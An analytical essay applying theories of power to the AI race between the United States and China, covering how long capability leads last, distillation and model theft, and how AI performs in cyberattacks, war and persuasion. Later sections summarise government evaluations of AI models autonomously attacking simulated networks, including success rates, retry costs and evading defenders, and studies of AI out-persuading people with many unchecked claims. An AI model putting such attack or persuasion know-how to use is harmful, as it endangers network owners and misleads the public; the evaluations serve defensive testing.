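A resource can also hurt its holder in the wrong context. Baldwin notes that a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would certainly lose. Having nuclear weapons also makes it harder for a country to get one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations.

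This is why he rejects the idea that governments should simply prepare for the worst. A family that saves money is better prepared for both small and large troubles, since it can use the same savings to pay a doctor or a builder. But a government that prepares for one danger may be less able to deal with another. For example, preparing to live without foreign trade may weaken its position in trade negotiations.

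AI can be a liability too. An agent that can break into other organisations' computers would be valuable to a military cyber unit. For OpenAI, the same ability led to investigations and a pause in training after the break-in at Hugging Face. A country that cuts off a rival's access to its models may win that dispute, but its other customers will see that they could be cut off too and may look for another supplier.

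### Power without an open dispute

In every case so far, someone has been trying to get somebody else to do something. Critics of Dahl argued that looking only at such cases leaves out power that never leads to an open dispute. His 1961 study of New Haven looked at who got proposals adopted in three policy areas. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that some people can keep an issue from coming up at all, and so win without appearing in a study of decisions.

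*The Age of Pre-emptive Power* (Tumin and Edelmann, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that may determine which cases an investigator sees first. If the investigator never reaches the cases at the bottom of the queue, they are dropped without anyone deciding to drop them, and whoever chose how to rank them has influenced the outcome without persuading anyone.

The sociologist Steven Lukes added in 1974 that A can get B to act differently by changing what B wants. Baldwin's example is the United States' alleged success in getting other countries to embrace free-market economics. For AI, Tumin and Edelmann mention systems that decide which stories people see in their feeds. This kind of power is hard to detect, because people whose preferences have changed offer no resistance, and an observer has to guess what they would otherwise have wanted.

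Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy, emphasised the power to shape the conditions in which others make their choices. In *States and Markets* (1988) she located this power in the four structures of security, production, finance and knowledge. It can affect people whom nobody meant to influence. When the American central bank raises interest rates, it is usually trying to influence the American economy, but it also affects borrowers all over the world. Tumin and Edelmann extend Strange's idea to data, models, platforms and computing resources. They argue that AI creates a further form of power, because a system that forecasts events and acts on its forecasts can rule out some options before anyone knows there is a decision to make. Their paper is a proposal for discussion, with examples but no measurements, and much of what it describes could equally count as control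 of the agenda.

Barnett and Duvall, in *Power in International Politics* (2005), sort ideas about power into four types. The types differ in whether power works through what actors do to one another or through the relations that make them the actors they are, and in whether it works directly or at a distance.

| | Direct | At a distance |
|---|---|---|
| Through what actors do to one another | Compulsory power: one government forces another to change its policy | Institutional power: the rules of an organisation determine who may take part in its decisions |
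| Through relations that make actors what they are | Structural power: master and slave exist only in relation to each other, and have very different abilities | Productive power: widely shared ideas create new kinds of actor, such as the human rights activist |

By this classification, most arguments about leads in AI concern compulsory power. A country that trails in AI may still have institutional power if it helps write the rules under which others sell their models.

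Baldwin replies that Dahl's approach can handle most of this if analysts specify who is affected and on what issue. Keeping an issue off an agenda then counts as influence over the agenda, and changing what people want counts as influence over their wishes. Dahl's concept also does not require A to intend the effect. Baldwin accepts that a theory of structures without actors or causation would be a different subject.

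He also finds Barnett and Duvall's definition narrower than Dahl's in some ways, because it leaves out persuasion and cooperation that benefits both sides. The difference matters for AI exports. If a government adopts American technical standards because it likes the American models it has bought, both countries may gain. This would still be American influence under Dahl's definition if the government would not have adopted the standards otherwise.

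### Waltz's case for overall capability

Kenneth Waltz, probably the most influential theorist of international relations in the late twentieth century, thought analysts could and should rank states by overall capability. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he wrote that the economic, military and other capabilities of states "cannot be sectored and separately weighed". A state's rank depended on the combination of its population and territory, natural resources, economy, armed forces, and political stability and competence.

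The best reason to assess capabilities together is that governments use one kind of strength to make up for another. A rich country can buy weapons, and a well-armed one can protect its trade. If an analyst scores each capability separately, the total will miss what a government can do by combining them. Waltz also objected to inferring power from results. A strong state can fail because of bad luck or because it attempted something very difficult, so one failure does not prove it is weak.

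The second point is sound, but it is an objection to careless use of Dahl's definition more than to the definition itself. Under that definition, a strong state can greatly raise the chance of an outcome and still not get it. On the first point, Baldwin answers that Waltz never says what standard he uses to score his list. Baldwin suspects that Waltz is judging how well each state would do in a war. An analyst can legitimately use that context but should say so, because a country that would win a major war may lose to guerrillas.

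Baldwin grants that a country with a large economy can probably influence more people on more matters than one with a small economy, other things being equal. This is much of what Waltz needs to rank countries roughly by power. It also suggests that the American advantage in compute is useful in general, even if nobody can say how much it would help in a particular dispute.

There is also a practical argument for such rankings. Joseph Nye, who introduced the term "soft power", observed that political leaders prefer to think of power as resources because resources seem concrete and measurable. Baldwin replies that most leaders fight only one war and want to know whether they will win that one. But governments have to order chips and build power stations years before they know which disputes they will face. They could still follow Baldwin's method by estimating how useful the chips would be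 in several likely disputes, as long as they state which disputes they considered.

### Art's case that force is fungible

The political scientist Robert Art challenged Baldwin on military power, the resource that international relations scholars study most. In *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996), Art argued that military power also helps states in non-military matters. It can do so through spill-over, as when the security that an army provides makes trade and investment safer, or through linkage, when a government deliberately ties its military help to a concession on another issue.

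In a well-known case of linkage, American military strength helped to change West Germany's monetary policy. In the 1960s, foreign central banks could exchange their dollars for American gold, and the United States was running short of it. West Germany depended on American troops for its defence, and Washington was pressing it to help pay for them. In 1967 the German central bank promised not to exchange its dollars for gold. Guzzini's example of weapons of mass destruction might suggest that this kind of influence is unlikely.

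France had American protection too, but it exchanged large sums for gold in the same decade and left NATO's military command in 1966. The United States had the same army in both cases, but the two governments differed in how much they feared losing American protection. The German case therefore supports Art's claim that force can work outside military matters, and the French case supports Baldwin's claim that the effect of force depends on whom a state is trying to influence.

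Art, and later Waltz, also suggested that power becomes more fungible as a state acquires more of it. Baldwin disputed this in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), and in his handbook chapter he uses money to explain the objection. Rich people can buy more things than poor people, but a rich person's dollar is no more fungible than a poor person's. Fungibility concerns the uses of a given amount of a resource, so having more of the resource does not make it more fungible.

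Baldwin is right about the meaning of the word, though Art's point may still matter in practice. A country with ten fighter planes probably needs all of them at home, while one with a thousand can lend some to an ally in return for a favour. Each plane is equally versatile in both cases, but the country with more planes can influence more governments. Similarly, nine times the compute would not make a chip more versatile, but it would let a country train a new model, defend its networks and supply its allies at the same time. The value of a large stock therefore depends on both how many uses each unit has and how many units the country can spare.

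### Whether AI could be more like money

An AI system that could do most cognitive work would be harder to reconcile with Baldwin's view than any army, because it would be useful in so many contexts. Time and information are near the top of his list of fungible resources, and such a system would provide a great deal of both. It could also earn money. The same data centre could be used to design a missile and prepare a government's position for trade talks on the same day, while a nuclear weapon has few uses beyond deterrence and war.

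Such an AI system would also supply skill. Baldwin treats skill as a resource, and governments need it in nearly every context, whether they are threatening, bargaining or persuading. In his card-game analogy, the system's owner would be an expert at both bridge and poker. That expertise would help a great deal with an average hand, but even an expert cannot turn a bridge hand into a good poker hand.

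Baldwin's argument could hold even if an AI system can do many kinds of work, because it concerns influence over people, who may refuse. An AI lawyer might draft an excellent treaty, and the other government might still reject it because its voters would see signing as a humiliation. Money avoids much of this difficulty because shopkeepers accept it from nearly anyone, knowing that others will accept it from them. Governments do not yet accept AI labour in exchange for territory or votes at the United Nations, and many would not trade those for anything.

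The challenge to Baldwin's view succeeds only if the same amount of AI greatly raises the chance of success against many different governments and on many unrelated issues. The gain would have to last after the other side responded, whether by using its own AI or by refusing to deal, and AI could only rarely become a liability. If all this were true, knowing who was trying to get whom to do what would add little to a prediction based on the strength of each side's AI.

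This would be hard to establish by comparing countries, because those with the most capable AI are also rich and well armed. Researchers would learn more from cases in which a government gained or lost access to a strong model while its wealth and weapons stayed about the same. If the government's success changed on trade, borders and votes alike, that would be evidence of high fungibility. If it changed only on tasks done mostly by the model, such as finding flaws in software, Baldwin's view would hold.

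An AI system that could reliably change what people want would most directly threaten Baldwin's argument. His examples assume that an actor can't change its target's values, as with the masochist who doesn't mind a beating. An actor who could change those values could get around many kinds of resistance. But the targets would have to keep listening, and a government that suspected such an attempt could restrict the system or stop its officials from using it.

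Baldwin proposes that analysts start by assuming that a resource works only in particular contexts, and revise that assumption as evidence of fungibility appears. He does not rule out highly fungible resources, but the burden of proof falls on those who expect AI to work almost everywhere. They could meet part of it by showing that AI is more fungible than armies or oil, even if it is far less fungible than money.

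## How long a lead in capability lasts

A lead in capability can become decisive only if it lasts long enough for someone to use it. If a rival catches up in seven months, the leader has that long to build weapons, win concessions or speed up its own research enough to pull further ahead. People who think compute or adoption matters more care less about such a short lead, because data centres and trained workforces take years to build. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". But when Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down, nobody had a clear answer.

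### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Tests of AI models differ in difficulty, and few models take all of them. Epoch AI therefore combines the results of many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the model's capability C, the test's difficulty D, and a number s for how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones:

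expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty gets half the marks. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both models' tests. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150.

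On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, about five months after an American model first passed that score. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had scored 149.7 in November 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 five days later.

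This estimate of Kimi's lag could easily be wrong by a few months. Epoch puts Kimi's score between 148.4 and 159.3. At the bottom of that range, Kimi would have been about eight months behind, and at the top it would have beaten the American models then on sale. The American scores are uncertain too, but some of the errors probably affect both countries' models alike, which would make the real range for the lag narrower. An average over three years is still more reliable than any single comparison.

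Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which suggests that Chinese models also trailed by less than their long-run average in early 2026.

The gap between open and closed models averaged eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. An open-model developer improving at OpenAI's pace would thus need about eight months to reach the closed models' current score, even though closed models had passed the open models' score only four months earlier. The two figures differ because the frontier hardly moved between August and November 2025 and then rose quickly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 argues that the gap that matters is the time one country takes to develop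 capabilities another already has. The eight-month figure is closer to that measure than the four-month figure.

Rankings can also change suddenly when a company releases a new model. Kimi K3 ranked third on the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026 but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Later that autumn, Tom's Hardware reported scores on the same index of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said the lag might grow to nine months. Part of the difference comes from Artificial Analysis's new tests, because Chinese models do worse on some of them. In Epoch's comparison of two slightly older models, GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was six to seven months, close to the long-run average.

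### Stanford's 2.7%

By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The number comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview scored 1,464.

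The difference of 39 points is indeed 2.7% of 1,464, but the percentage means very little. Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only differences count:

chance that A wins the vote = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's score − B's score)/400))

With a difference of 39 points, voters who choose a winner prefer Claude about 56% of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, that rate would stay the same, but the gap as a percentage of the score would shrink to 1.6%.

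Two models can nearly tie in votes even when one is many months behind the other. Most people ask ordinary questions, which both models answer well, and they may vote for a friendlier tone or a neater layout. Epoch's index includes problems that only the strongest models can solve. In the same month, Kimi K2.5, one of the best Chinese models in Epoch's data, scored 148, which American models had passed with GPT-5 seven months earlier. People would hardly notice that lag when asking for a recipe, but they might when looking for flaws in a bank's software.

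Stanford's figure for the gap between US and Chinese models in May 2023 was 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on various tests. Its figure from the spring, 2.7%, is a share of an Arena score, so comparing the two does not show how much the gap has narrowed. Bloomberg Intelligence, using another measure, found a gap of 6% in mid-2026, down from 10 to 15% over the previous year, as The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports. Bloomberg called this a record low, though it is more than twice Stanford's spring figure. None of these percentages measures how long China would need to catch up.

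### Models nobody outside has tested

Epoch measures the lead using the dates when models go on sale. American laboratories often use their strongest models internally for months before release, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to Epoch's average, which makes the American lead about nine months. The two months are a personal estimate that outsiders cannot check.

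The lead in unreleased models matters most to people who expect AI to speed up AI research, since a laboratory can use a new model to help develop its successor before anybody else has access to it. Rivals also cannot train on the outputs of a model they cannot use. ChinaTalk argues that if American laboratories held back every new model for another six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new material to learn from, so the true gap might hardly change. The gap between public models would still appear to shrink, because American progress would seem to have stopped while Chinese developers caught up with last year's models.

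### What the compute gap would predict

Chinese laboratories are less far behind American ones than the gap in compute might suggest. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that the top American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts. IFP infers from how capabilities have risen with compute in the past that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months.

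A simple formula reproduces these numbers:

lead in months = T × log₂(R)

R is the ratio of the two sides' compute, and T is the number of months it takes the effective compute behind the best models to double, counting better algorithms as well as more chips. An R of 16 is four doublings, so a 13-month lead means T is 3.25 months, or growth of about 13 times a year. This rate is plausible, because Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grew four to five times a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result roughly threefold a year, which together make 12 to 15 times. 80,000 Hours says distillation is equivalent to having four times as many chips, which is two doublings, or 6.5 months, so the two accounts agree.

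The published compute ratios differ widely, though, and the result depends on which one is right:

| American compute relative to Chinese | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation is worth four times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 5.9 months | none |
| 5 times | 7.5 months | 1 month |
| 9 times | 10.3 months | 3.8 months |
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |

Only the last row shows both a large effect from distillation and a final lead close to the one Epoch measured. With Parrack's compute ratio of 3.5 between a leading laboratory in each country, compute alone would explain most of the observed lag, and there would be almost nothing for distillation to make up.

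IFP's estimate also assumes that the two sides use their compute about equally well and spend similar shares of it on training. ChinaTalk defends the first assumption by citing Epoch's Anson Ho, who sees little reason why laboratories with few chips should find better algorithms faster than laboratories with many. The weakest part of the estimate is the value it gives to distillation, which IFP calibrated on scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with small models. Distillation that greatly improves a small model's mathematics may add less to a large model that is already good at it. Other estimates are similar but vary a lot. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times, thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation.

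Anthropic goes further, saying that closing the gaps in export controls and stopping distillation might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower figure is consistent with IFP's estimate. Under the formula, a 24-month lead would require about 170 times China's compute and no distillation. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Even if the compute each side could use reached that ratio, the formula would give a lead of only about 18 months. A 24-month lead would therefore require either a far larger advantage in chips than anyone now measures or slower growth in effective compute.

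### How rivals catch up

Part of China's progress comes from its own researchers, data and chips, and part from the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask what the gap would be if American developers slowed down. The answer depends on which routes from American laboratories to Chinese ones stay open.

Published research is the oldest way for competitors to catch up and the hardest to block, because seeing that something works may be enough to make others try it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares this to the four-minute mile. Laboratories can stop publishing their methods, but they can hardly sell a product without revealing that it exists. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its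 release and with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch still doubts that such imitation can close the whole gap.

Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs, though visas and better pay can keep them from leaving. Several Chinese laboratories have prominent staff who returned from America, but they are exceptions. Of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-trained researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, according to Qian. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. However, Stanford found that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017.

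A follower can also wait for prices to fall. American laboratories pay a premium for the newest datasets and training environments, which are sets of tasks that a model attempts and is scored on. Suppliers often sell the same material more widely and far more cheaply a few months later. ChinaTalk points out that a laboratory that waits could spend the savings on something else. The US government could restrict these sales as it restricts chip sales, but it could not stop training from becoming cheaper in general.

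Open weights let a developer start from a model that someone else has already trained. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports that, according to some people in the industry, DeepSeek supplies a strong base model and other Chinese laboratories close the rest of the gap with further training of their own. American policy could discourage American companies from releasing their weights, but it can't withdraw a Chinese model that people around the world have already downloaded. Open weights therefore limit the leader's advantage over other countries as well as over China. By Epoch's figures, a government that does no AI research but has enough chips can run a model about four months behind the best closed ones.

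### Distillation and the attempts to stop it

Developers distil models for many ordinary purposes. Black Forest Labs, for example, distilled its own premium image generator into smaller versions (CNAS, 2026). A developer can target a particular skill by choosing which questions to ask the original model, and a rival can do this without the owner's permission. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models in this way.

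Experts disagree about how much Chinese developers gain from distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that distilling a frontier model gives a new model a very good start in reasoning, but denies that this is the main source of Chinese progress. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also finds that distillation does not fully explain that progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as "very jagged", with large gains in skills for which a laboratory lacks its own training process. An average lag of seven months may therefore include a much shorter lag in some skills and a longer one in others.

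Programming is probably one of the skills with a short lag. Of the 16 million exchanges with Chinese companies that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, about 13 million came from MiniMax, which concentrated on programming by AI agents. Alibaba's later campaign of 151 million exchanges targeted software engineering and long tasks. Programming is also the skill an AI system most needs for AI research and for breaking into computers, so rivals may trail by less than the general gap where a lead would matter most.

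Laboratories can slow distillation more easily than most other ways that rivals catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers collect 90 to 99% less data as a result, though the measures may cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI reports that its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to less than 1%. Both companies have an interest in showing that their defences work, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some also sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. In programming, hiding the reasoning still leaves the model's code and tool use visible, and a rival can run the code to see which answers are worth copying.

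Even successful copying might not help a rival take the lead. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thought distillation could keep closing the gap but would make overtaking the leader difficult. *The Imitation Trap* compares distillation to the Soviet Union's copying of American microchips, which left Soviet engineers dependent on each new American design. A rival that relies on copying would slow down if the leader did, at least in the skills it copies.

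### Whether copying can keep up with automated research

All these estimates come from a period when people did most of the research. In his 2019 argument about soft takeoff, Kokotajlo answered the objection that rivals would copy a leader by pointing out that copying happens at human speed. Spies, recruiters and engineers would still need months to obtain and reproduce a discovery, and a leader whose AI did the research would make far more progress in those months than leaders make now.

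Some copying is already faster than that. The Straits Times reports that Chinese companies have developed software to automate distillation. A follower could also use its own AI to try to reproduce the leader's results, although that AI would be weaker than the leader's.

A finished model could be stolen in hours. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a single hard drive. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in a little over two hours. The data needed to train a model can take up much more space. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 drives of training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to fly home with the trained model.

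If the stolen model can do AI research, the thief can use it to make further progress. From then on, the gap depends largely on how much compute each side has. Suppose the leader's AI makes research ten times as fast as before, and a rival with a ninth of the compute steals it. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, the rival works a third as fast with the same model. The theft closes the gap, but six months later the leader has made 60 months of progress at the old pace and the rival 20, so the leader is 40 months ahead. The rival could close the gap again by stealing the newer model. Good security would then matter more than it does today, since each month without a theft would add almost seven months of old-pace progress to the lead.

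## Whether a better model wins in different kinds of contest

A rival that trails by seven months loses only the contests in which that gap matters. Baldwin expected any resource to work in some contexts and fail in others, and researchers have now measured what AI can do in several, from breaking into computer networks to raising money for charity. They compared models with older models, human experts or beginners using a search engine, so a good result does not establish that a model would succeed against a government trying to stop it.

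### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to find out whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself. The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

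Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, did much worse. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested it jointly with AISI and found that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi finished one attempt in ten. The two institutes also had models try to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The strongest models achieved the most serious kind of attack on about 20 of the flaws, while Kimi didn't achieve it on any.

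Long attacks magnify small differences between models. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, then:

chance of finishing = (success rate per step)^32

| Model | Attempts finished | Success rate per step | Attempts needed for a 90% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 in 10 | 93.1% | 22 |
| Mythos Preview (first version), GPT-5.5 | 3 in 10 | 96.3% | 7 |
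| Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 in 10 | 98.4% | 3 |

These rates are rough because each model had only ten attempts. The last column suggests that an attacker with a weaker model can make up for much of the difference by trying more times. AISI put the cost of a full attempt with GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, at about $46, so 22 attempts at that price would cost about $1,000. Using more computation on each attempt also helps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models and finds that each tenfold increase in computation adds a roughly constant amount of progress, with no sign yet of a limit.

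An attacker can keep retrying only if nobody notices the failed attempts. Suppose that 30% of attempts on a defended network alert someone who then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of succeeding before that happens is s/(s + d), where s is the chance that an attempt succeeds and d is the chance that it raises the alarm. That would be 25% for Kimi and 67% for the newer Mythos Preview. A better model therefore matters most against a closely watched target, which AISI did not simulate. "The Last Ones" had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the models started with access to the network.

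In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder network, "Zero Energy", which had stronger protection and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed attempt, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts the number of completed attempts at 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Success was also cheaper with the newer of the two, at a typical cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

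### From a simulated network to a defended state

Even "Zero Energy" was easier than a well-defended network. It had automatic protection, but no security team responded to the intrusion. AISI had also let the models start further inside the network than it intended, and it had switched off the safeguards that limit what ordinary customers can do with them. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

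A state has thousands of networks and can disconnect some and rebuild others from backups. An intruder who only wants to copy secrets doesn't need the victim to give way, so a better model could bring a direct advantage in espionage. Compellence is harder because an attacker who wants to force a government to change its policy has to make a threat, and a threat specific enough to be believed may reveal which system to repair. The tests therefore support the claim that a leader in AI could steal and disrupt more than its rivals, but they provide little evidence about whether it could dictate terms.

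Recent cyberattacks have mostly not needed the best model. The NCSC has recorded more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the attackers used cheap open-weight models or bought access to other models from illicit resellers. They exploited weaknesses that organisations had neglected for years. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the main change was speed. A seven-month lead in models therefore adds little against a company that has neglected its security.

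### Early access for defenders

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing alongside Mythos Preview in April 2026. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes the project as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival laboratories and other companies. Early access of this kind lets defenders search their own software for flaws with a very strong model, and gives them time to make repairs before most attackers have a model as good.

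AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that defenders have four to seven months before an open-weight model matches the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The time can be shorter for a particular attack. Moonshot released Kimi K3 exactly 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Kimi occasionally finished the attack "The Last Ones". By average number of steps completed, though, Kimi was closer to Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older.

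How much defenders gain from this time depends on how fast they make repairs. Suppose they know how to fix a flaw on the first day, and each month the owners of a given share of the remaining systems install the fix:

| Share of remaining systems fixed each month | Fixed after 4 months | Fixed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 79% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |

Owners who install fixes at the faster rate are better protected after four months than slower owners are after seven. A country could therefore gain more from installing fixes quickly than from extending its AI lead by three months.

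Some evidence suggests that the searching works. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for faults in a test copy of its research platform. It found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Nobody knows how many faults the models missed. Early access also gives no head start against a state that has trained or stolen an equally good model, because that state doesn't have to wait for an open-weight release.

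### War

American forces used Claude in operations against Iran, but that does not establish how much it helped. A model can sort intelligence, propose targets and draft plans, which could let commanders strike more targets in a day. To measure the gain, someone would have to compare similar operations with and without the model, counting mistaken strikes as well as successful ones. The gain also depends on everything else the force needs to carry out strikes. If planners already find 300 targets a day and the air force can strike only 200, a model that finds 3,000 helps only if it picks better ones.

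Faster operations may not bring the political result a government wants. In 2003 American and British forces took Baghdad within three weeks, but American troops were still fighting insurgents there years later. In Dahl's terms, speed gives a country power over its enemy only if it makes the enemy's government more likely to concede. Striking quickly could do that, for example by destroying missiles before the enemy can hide them. But if haste leads to mistakes that kill civilians, it could harden the enemy's resistance, even if the number of targets struck is just as high.

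Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that the most advanced models may not be the ones that matter most in war. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. The "mirage" is the belief that a system's danger depends mainly on how much compute its developers used to build it. Officials find this belief convenient because they can count chips and computations but can't easily measure how someone intends to use a model. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for instance, set a threshold of 10^26 training operations, far more than it takes to train a small system that recognises one kind of target.

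Gupta and Reddie describe two military uses of AI that did not require a frontier model. In the first, Ukraine's armed forces use many systems whose models have millions of parameters, about a thousandth as many as the smallest LLMs, and run on small computers roughly a fourteenth as powerful as an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. The second involves a dataset of Chinese origin, made to train a model to pick out radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers.

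A cheap system can be a better choice than a more capable one. As a rough calculation, suppose one drone hits its target 60% of the time and a more advanced one 90% of the time. If the advanced drone costs more than one and a half times as much, the same money buys more hits with the cheap one. The advanced drone can still be worth the higher price if each miss seriously harms the attacker, for instance by revealing its position.

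Gupta and Reddie show that small models are useful in war, but they do not compare them with larger models doing the same job. Their argument is strongest for weapons, which armed forces need in large numbers and which have little room for computers. It is weaker for planning, because a headquarters can use a model in a distant data centre, and one good plan may help every unit. Gupta and Reddie also say that compute controls miss dangers from cyber operations. The wave of attacks on British organisations supports this, but the tests of Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the strongest models have been well ahead against harder targets.

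### Persuasion

AI has beaten some of the best human persuaders, at least in written conversation with strangers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The researchers assigned partners at random and didn't tell participants whether theirs was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

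| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Extra points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their earlier conversations, but it still beat them.

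AI seems to have won by writing more. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and delays, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

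If speed and volume explain the result, the leader in AI may gain little over a close rival, because slightly weaker models also write much faster than people. The experiments do not settle this, because they compared AI with humans. They are evidence about campaigns with AI competing against campaigns without it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had the same model, its developer would have influence, because it could decide which positions the model argues for.

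In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, they found no remaining effect on donations in either group. In the political experiments, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

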